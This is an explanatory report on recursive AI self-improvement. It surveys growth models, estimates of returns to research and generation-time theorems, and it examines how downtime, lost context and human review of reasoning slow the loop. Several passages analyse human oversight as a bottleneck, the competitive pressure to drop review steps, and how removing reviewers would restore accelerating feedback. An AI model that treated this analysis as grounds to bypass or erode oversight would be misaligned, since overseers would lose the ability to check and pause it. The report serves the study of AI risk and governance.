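# Operational constraints on AI self-improvement: downtime, loss of internal state and oversight of reasoning

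## What is AI self-improvement, and what could hold it up?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good only implied the repetition, in which each system builds a successor that is a better designer than itself.

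Good assumed that a better designer will keep finding sufficiently better designs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this need not hold, because ideas may get harder to find or the loop may run short of inputs such as human labour, computing power or data. Good also did not say how long each step would take. His premises allow for a machine that designs its successor in a week or one that takes three years, but people would have much less time to react in the first case.

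### What the term covers now

Researchers use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses, and Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term because they find its usage inconsistent. In the loosest sense it means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, required a system that "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory might meet his test, but buying more memory would not. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where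 the gains soon taper off. Ord's sense is the most useful for studying delays, because a delay can matter long before AI does all the work.

AI self-improvement in 2026 mostly takes what Yampolskiy called the indirect form, a company's research process in which people and AI systems work together and AI does a growing share. By May 2026, for example, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Yampolskiy doubted that such mixed teams counted as self-improvement, since the scientists in them stay as they are. Many people still picture what he called the direct form, a single program rewriting its own code. In 2015 he knew of no working example, and one of his illustrations suggests why it is hard. If a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to itself, the first pass might gain 20%, the next 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

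Ord lists six routes by which AI could improve AI. It could develop tools for making faster chips, design better chips for existing factories, make the next model cheaper to train, or make the next model more capable. It could also adjust its own learned settings or the software around it, and only these last two routes look much like a program rewriting itself.

### What a model consists of

Most of these systems are large language models, which are long calculations that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, often many billions of them, and they store what the model has learned.

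A training run sets the weights. Computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with what came next, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times on a cluster of thousands of chips. Developers call this stage pretraining. In post-training, they keep adjusting the weights with narrower material, for instance by having the model attempt coding problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct solutions.

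After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a model working on a task does not learn it the way an employee would. Everything specific to the task, including the instructions, the relevant files and the output of earlier commands, has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The model writes some of this text itself. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent is a model together with software, called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes and puts the results back into the context window.

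### One round, step by step

One round of AI self-improvement starts with a hunch, for example that a model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. The round ends with a better model that can work on the next hunch.

Choosing the idea takes almost no computing power, but for now it depends heavily on people. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. These results are consistent with the models being useful for a second opinion but not ready to set the research agenda, though a Claude model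 is a weak judge of other Claude models.

The next step is writing the code, which agents can often do in hours. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, even though an automated reviewer reads each proposed change first.

The next step is the small experiment, which trains one small model on the new order and another on the old, then compares them. This takes chips, which a company has in limited supply, and a result at small scale may not hold at a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, see the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. In a project at Anthropic, for example, agents worked on the problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative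 hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

If the idea still looks good, it goes into a large training run. A person has to approve the expense, and the run then needs many chips and, according to Chan and colleagues, currently takes three months or more in some cases. Adding researchers, human or AI, does little to speed up a run that is under way, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. Developers can get around this by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by making training more efficient, so that a given level of capability requires less of it. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

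Evaluating the finished model requires chips to run the tests, time where the tests involve long tasks, and people to interpret the results. AI agents already generate test material and summarise findings, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research describe in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Senior decision-makers, such as chief executives and safety committees, still decide whether to go ahead.

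Putting the new model to work on the next round is the quick part. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas producing better hardware takes years because it depends on factories. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, which varies widely between his six routes. Changing an agent's harness requires no new training run, while a new chip may need a new production line.

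Speeding up one step shortens the round by at most the time that step took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a round lasts 100 days, including 40 days of coding and ten days of waiting for approval. If agents make the coding instantaneous, the round still lasts 60 days, and the wait for approval grows from a tenth of the round to a sixth. This is the main reason to take seriously delays that look trivial today, since they can become a large share of the round without getting any longer.

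### Three ways to lose time

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow AI self-improvement: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that simply takes time. Most of the modelling concerns the first few, and they write that direct evidence on the last is lacking. Most of the ordinary problems of running a large computing operation fall under that last friction, including downtime, the loss of what a system was holding in memory, and the need for overseers to read and check a system's reasoning.

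One incident at Anthropic can illustrate all three constraints, with some alterations. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

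Those crashes did happen, and they are an example of downtime. They lowered the cluster's availability, which is the share of calendar time a system spends doing useful work. A crash doesn't have to erase all of a run's progress, because engineers regularly save a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after an interruption. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find the fault and restart.

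If a restart had instead erased the agent's context window ninety minutes into the search, the weights would have been intact and the model as capable as before. But the agent would have lost its list of the settings it had already ruled out, and would have had to start the search again unless it had also saved notes to a file. A system's internal state is what it holds at a given moment: its weights, its working context and any stored memory. A reset is an event that erases some or all of that state. The harm depends on which part is erased. Losing the only copy of the weights would undo months of training, while losing a context might set the work back by an afternoon.

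For the third constraint, suppose instead that the fix was ready after two hours, but under company rules nobody could apply it until an engineer had read the chain of thought behind it. The cluster would stay down until the engineer finished reading, whether they discovered that the agent had switched off something important or found nothing wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite a broader figure from Anthropic, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input of any kind. The same hardware can serve other sessions meanwhile, so the figure is better evidence of waiting than of wasted computing power.

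Reviewing a system's reasoning also has to be useful enough to justify the delay. Researchers use the word monitorability for how well an overseer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Even when review causes no delay, keeping monitorability high may require a developer to reject a more capable design because its reasoning is harder to follow.

### Faults and orders

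Hardware failures, full context windows and the minimum length of a training run are engineering limits, and companies work to reduce them. AI can help with that work, as it did in the debugging incident, so at least some of these limits will probably loosen as self-improvement proceeds.

An imposed limit is one set by someone with authority. Ord's examples include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a cap on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. In 2015, Yampolskiy asked whether people could pause the process at any point and for as long as they chose. Better engineering does not by itself shorten such a pause, and an overseer can in principle make it last as long as seems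 necessary.

Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing each remaining human step to AI, because each such step causes a relatively larger delay once the others are fast. Amdahl's law therefore also creates pressure to remove human oversight. Anthropic makes the related point that a single company could pause at once, but that this would mainly change who is in the lead. A broader pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need some way to verify that the others had stopped.

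The same stoppage can be of either kind. A cluster may stop because of a power failure or because of an ordered pause, a halt that a developer or government decides on. An agent may lose its context in a crash, or an overseer may wipe it on purpose. Review is the most mixed case, since a company would want some of it even if no overseer required it. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service before they reached users. Review can save time on repairs, so not all the time spent on it should be counted as lost.

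### Why the rate matters

Whether any of this slowing is welcome depends on what else has to happen in the meantime. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if research were fully automated, returns to research stayed at the levels their sources estimate, and no other bottleneck appeared. These are large assumptions, but if they held, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If a safety evaluation still took three months, the field would advance by two and a half years' worth of present-day progress before the evaluators could report.

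Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, which includes safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is going on. He also worries that larger jumps between released models would deprive people of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. Lawmaking is slower still, and much of it follows fixed calendars. Anthropic notes, for example, that greater intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows.

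The mismatch varies by field. Chan and colleagues contrast computer security, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, with biology. There, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but someone would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. They also acknowledge that AI could accelerate safety research. Slower progress would delay medical cures as well as the dangers.

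A delay is also less useful if it affects only one developer. Anthropic thinks extra time to deal with the technology would probably be good, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. If a fault stops one company for a month while its rivals carry on, legislators and evaluators gain very little extra time.

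## How do researchers model the speed of self-improvement?

To estimate the effect of a delay, researchers first need a model of how fast self-improvement would go without it. Most begin with an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and that others have since applied to AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025) begin with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A company has AI that can do all of its research and a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But the easy ideas are found first, so the next doubling requires more papers. If it requires six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that requires 18, four researchers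 need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

If the second doubling instead requires only three papers, two researchers can write them in a month and a half. If the difficulty keeps rising at that slower rate, each doubling takes less time than the last. At the break-even point, each doubling requires twice as many papers as the one before but takes the same time, because the number of researchers has also doubled.

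### The growth equation

The standard equation expresses the same two effects without papers or whole researchers:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them will repeat each other's work, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

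The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could improve software by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as software improves. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers have already used up some easy gains. One of these was removing duplicated text from training data.

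Now let AI do the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research labour is L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, software efficiency grows exponentially. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. Roughly, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

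Computing power affects the growth rate but not r. A company with more chips will improve its software faster at every stage, but in this model extra chips cannot turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

Eth and Davidson work through cases with r above and below 1, assuming that the first doubling of software takes a month and that no effort is duplicated. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which they very roughly compare with the current yearly improvement in the most capable systems, including the gains from better and more plentiful hardware. So progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1.

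If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Any number of doublings takes less than 82 days in total, so software in the model passes every finite level before then. This is called singular growth, and no real system could do it. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the chips, though they don't know how far away those limits are.

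Duplicated effort makes both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual. If λ is 0.5 rather than 1, and β changes so that r stays the same, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last in the slowing case and 21% less time than the last in the accelerating case. The singular date in the accelerating case then moves from day 81 to about day 145. So an estimate of r alone isn't enough to predict how fast self-improvement would go.

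### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage, then the growth in research input must have been just enough to offset the rising difficulty of ideas. In that case r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind from several fields:

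| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but the last come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, because it relies on the same general methods as today's leading systems. Epoch compared the fall in the computing power needed to train an image recogniser with the rise in the number of authors publishing on the subject. Its range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. Counting authors is a crude measure of effort, since the average author may have become more or less productive. The figure for algorithms in general is cruder still. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about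 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might each double r, so their best guess rises to about 1 to 4. But computing power was growing quickly during this period, so researchers could run more experiments every year and may have been picking easy gains at each new scale. With the hardware held constant, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of an accelerating, software-only process at between 30% and 60% if AI could do all AI research and social factors didn't intervene. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and any one of them could move r from one side of 1 to the other.

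Tadepalli reaches a similar position in a different way. He separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Each has its own version of r, and both values must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the supply of AI labour keeps growing but can do only the same tasks, so the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

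His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast software efficiency has been improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

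### Splitting the feedback into parts

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback into parts that researchers can measure. They express each part as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In their baseline model, better software affects the next improvement in two ways. It changes how hard that improvement is to find, which is the effect of β in the growth equation. It also makes AI models more capable, so they do more research. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress can keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or staff.

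To bring in data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1. They put the first, the return to research effort, at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is how much capability improves when software gets more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks, and estimate this third number at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points.

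The remaining factor is how much each extra point of capability adds to research productivity. The product exceeds 1 only if each point adds at least 15%.

There is little direct evidence of how much productivity rises with each point a model gains, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Sustaining acceleration would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same period, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

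Different inputs could easily change this conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, as one estimate listed in the paper has it, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the reported gain would pass it. But the threshold rises if research input has been growing faster than the paper assumes. That may well be happening, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where they work, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

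Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, but improves much less at tasks whose results are hard to check. The feedback could then sustain itself within AI research while having little effect on the wider economy.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

The growth equation treats research labour as one quantity, so it leaves out Amdahl's law. Under that law, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

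1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work on a project. If it does that part ten times as fast as people did, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project goes only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before.

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, based on similar arithmetic. If the computing power needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up at first, then stalls as the other process comes to use nearly all the computing power. A process may also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

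Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can substitute for the remaining work. Tadepalli allows some substitution, so extra AI work on one task can partly make up for less human work on another. If AI does 90% of tasks and no substitution is possible, his formula gives the same tenfold ceiling as Amdahl's law. With the degree of substitution in his calibration, the ceiling rises to more than 360-fold, although research approaches it only if AI labour is practically unlimited.

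In his model, people always keep some of the tasks, but growth can still accelerate indefinitely as long as the share they keep shrinks fast enough. The capability condition would fail if that share stopped shrinking, for instance because a company permanently reserved certain decisions for people.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far labour can substitute for it. More labour might help a company choose and design its experiments better and learn more from each one, but the company still needs computing power to run them.

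Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the condition for accelerating growth is still that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, computing power limits useful research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

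They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

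But the largest models were also growing, so experiments at a similar scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

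Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite figures for OpenAI in 2024 showing that 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

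The disagreement is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They also argue that with more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. This works if small experiments remain informative. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, the extra size uses up the efficiency gain, and the company can run no more of them than before.

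### How many researchers can work at once?

In the growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ is above zero. In practice, adding researchers might eventually stop speeding it up, even with unlimited computing power.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

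Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on the research effort that a field can use at one time. "Parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates a team of agents, raises the ceiling. Useful research input is the lower of the effort available and the ceiling.

He distinguishes three cases in which growth would explode without the ceiling. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the ceiling makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

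Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over from people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their records without training. What happens afterwards depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which he says researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. Experimenters would have to distinguish crowding from the ordinary difficulty of finding more ideas.

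### Losses and delays in the loop

The models so far mostly assume that an improvement goes to work on the next one immediately and in full. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He asks whether the effect of a small improvement grows or dies away as it passes through successive rounds of development, much as an epidemiologist asks whether each infection leads to more than one other. His reproduction number is

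R = closure × gain / hardness

Gain is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. Hardness, like β in the growth equation, measures how quickly further improvements become more difficult. If R is above 1, each round of improvement has a larger effect than the last.

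Closure differs from autonomy. A company can have high closure if its staff efficiently evaluate and integrate AI-written work. Even a fully automated process has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation or is left out of the next model.

Delay, the time an improvement takes to make research more productive, affects how fast the amplification can go but is not part of R. Burtsev shows that the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most R in each delay period, however much research a company does. If R is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month delay, and at most 1.5-fold with a one-year delay.

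Now suppose the delay stays at six months, but evaluators reject half of the useful improvements along with the bad ones. Closure halves and R falls to 0.75, so the effect of each improvement dies away. Slow reviews and wrongful rejections may deprive a company of the same number of useful changes in a given month, but only wrongful rejections can stop the amplification altogether.

Nobody has directly measured gain, closure or hardness for AI research, and Burtsev presents his simulations as illustrations. He also warns against inferring R from the speed of progress, because a company can advance quickly through heavy spending while its R is below 1. R can also be above 1 for the whole industry while it is below 1 at every company, if companies adopt enough of each other's improvements. Low closure at one company might therefore not stop self-improvement across the industry.

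### Where an operating constraint enters

The growth equation has no term for downtime, lost memory or delays while an overseer finishes reading. Some modellers do consider related limits. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) treat power caps, throughput limits and evaluation gates as controls, and look for settings that rule out runaway growth. An operating constraint can enter the growth equation as a cut in research input, a minimum generation time, a continuing loss of accumulated knowledge, or a step that cannot be sped up. The effect depends greatly on where the constraint enters. The illustrative examples below reuse the earlier cases, with a first doubling of 30 days and, unless stated otherwise, no duplicated effort.

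A cut in research input is the mildest constraint. If a company's chips do useful work only 90% of the time, C falls to 0.9C. Growth is then 10% slower at every level of software, but r doesn't change. With an r of 3, the singular date moves from day 81 to day 90. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate falls by only 5%, because some of the lost work would have duplicated other work.

A minimum generation time, the shortest time in which one round can finish, has no effect at first. Suppose a round takes at least ten days and at most doubles software efficiency. With an r of 3, the first three doublings take 30, 19 and 12 days, the same as without a minimum. Later doublings would have taken 7.6 days, then 4.8 and so on, but now take ten days each. By day 81 software has doubled five times, whereas without the minimum it would have grown without limit. Once rounds reach the minimum, software can grow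 no faster than exponentially, however large r is. Training is one possible source of such a minimum, and Eth and Davidson cite a toy model in which Davidson studied the effect of retraining.

A leak means that some accumulated knowledge stops being useful or disappears. Whitfill and Wu suggest a reason why this might happen even without accidents, which is that algorithms that suit a small model may not suit a much larger one. If software loses a constant fraction δ (delta) of its efficiency per day, the equation becomes

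dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β) − δ · A

When r is below 1, the growth from research keeps slowing until it only replaces what leaks away, and progress stops. With an r of 0.7 and a leak a third as fast as the initial growth from research, software never gets beyond about 13 times its starting level. When r is above 1, growth accelerates if research initially adds more than the leak removes, and the leak matters less and less. If research initially adds less, software gets worse and there is no takeoff. A crash that loses an afternoon of an agent's work counts as lost research input rather than as part of the leak, unless it destroyed knowledge the company had been relying on.

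A step that limits how many improvements a company can use can restrict growth much more than one that only sets a minimum generation time. Suppose a safety committee takes two weeks to approve a batch of improvements of any size. Each batch can be larger than the last, so exponential growth remains possible. But if human reviewers must read every proposed change and can read only 100 a day, the company can use no more than 100 improvements a day, however many AI researchers it runs. Research input then stops rising with A, which breaks the feedback. Growth slows for any β above zero, even if r is far above 1. In the case where r is 3, software would eventually grow with the cube of elapsed time, which is slower than any exponential. To restore the feedback, the company would have to keep adding reviewers, let AI do the reviewing, or stop requiring a person to read every change.

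## What changes if each round of improvement takes a minimum time?

In the growth equation, every gain in software efficiency speeds up research immediately. Ord objects that AI improves in rounds, each of which takes time. He compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation usually describes steps that short well enough. But a round of AI improvement can take months or years, and Ord shows that singular growth is then possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter quickly enough.

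### Doublings that keep getting shorter

One of the early models of runaway improvement concerned hardware. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then pay for more artificial computer scientists, who would bring the cost down faster still. He wrote this as two equations:

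dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 · c

Here c is the size of the research community, which starts at 1 when it is all human, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

For any positive R, c becomes infinite at some finite date. With an R of 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, that date is 4.62 years away. With a hundredth of that spending, it is 21.51 years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

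Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

However many doublings there are, they all finish within four years.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, but every later doubling also takes three months. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. By the end of year six they are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start.

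### Ord's theorem

Ord writes T_n for the generation time, or length, of the nth round and A_n for the system's capability after n rounds. Capability stays level during a round and changes when the round ends. His theorem is that growth is singular if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite total.
- A_n grows without bound as n increases.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If A_n has a ceiling, capability never passes it, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and A_n has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level.

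Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, which may not happen even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. If speed rises in proportion to the number of rounds, so that they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total grows slowly but without limit, and singular growth is impossible. It is possible if speed rises with the square of the number of rounds, because they then take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on, and the total never passes 1.65 years.

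The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar boundary in continuous models. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), people and computers add to the world's knowledge, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, and if it rises with the square of knowledge, growth is singular. He then looked for something in between. In Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he tried a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of the quantity that is growing:

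dx/dt = x · (1 + log x)

This produces a double exponential, in which the logarithm of x grows exponentially. Moravec called this growth "vastly fast", but it has no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In continuous models, this requires a very particular equation, but Ord argues that it is the normal case when improvement happens in rounds. It occurs whenever each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last and the rounds cannot become short enough to produce a singularity.

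Two of Ord's examples show that singular growth can be far slower, for decades, than growth that is not singular. In the non-singular example, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth round, which ends just over two years in, takes it to a number with 620 digits. In the singular example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to capability. The singularity is about a century away, and after 50 years capability has only reached about 70.

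### What growth is possible with a minimum round

If each round takes at least three months, at most four can finish in a year. Capability grows linearly if each round adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each round adds a fixed percentage, as in the chip factory example.

The gain per round can also rise. Suppose four successive three-month rounds multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year, efficiency is 32,768 times its starting level. The average time per doubling falls from three months in the first round to less than two weeks in the last, even though each round still takes three months. Ord wants researchers to track generation time separately from doubling time because doubling time can fall through either shorter rounds or larger gains per round, and only shorter rounds can lead to singular growth.

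Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a fixed delay into the growth equation itself. They assume that an improvement takes a time D to reach the AI research workforce, so the labour available today depends on how good the software was D ago:

dA/dt = k · (C · A(t−D))^λ · A(t)^(1−β)

They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. During any period of length D, the workforce consists only of systems that were ready before the period began, so it is finite and can make only finite progress before the next period starts.

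If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold about six months later, and a hundred-millionfold about six months after that. With a one-month delay, the logarithm would double about every 2.1 months. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

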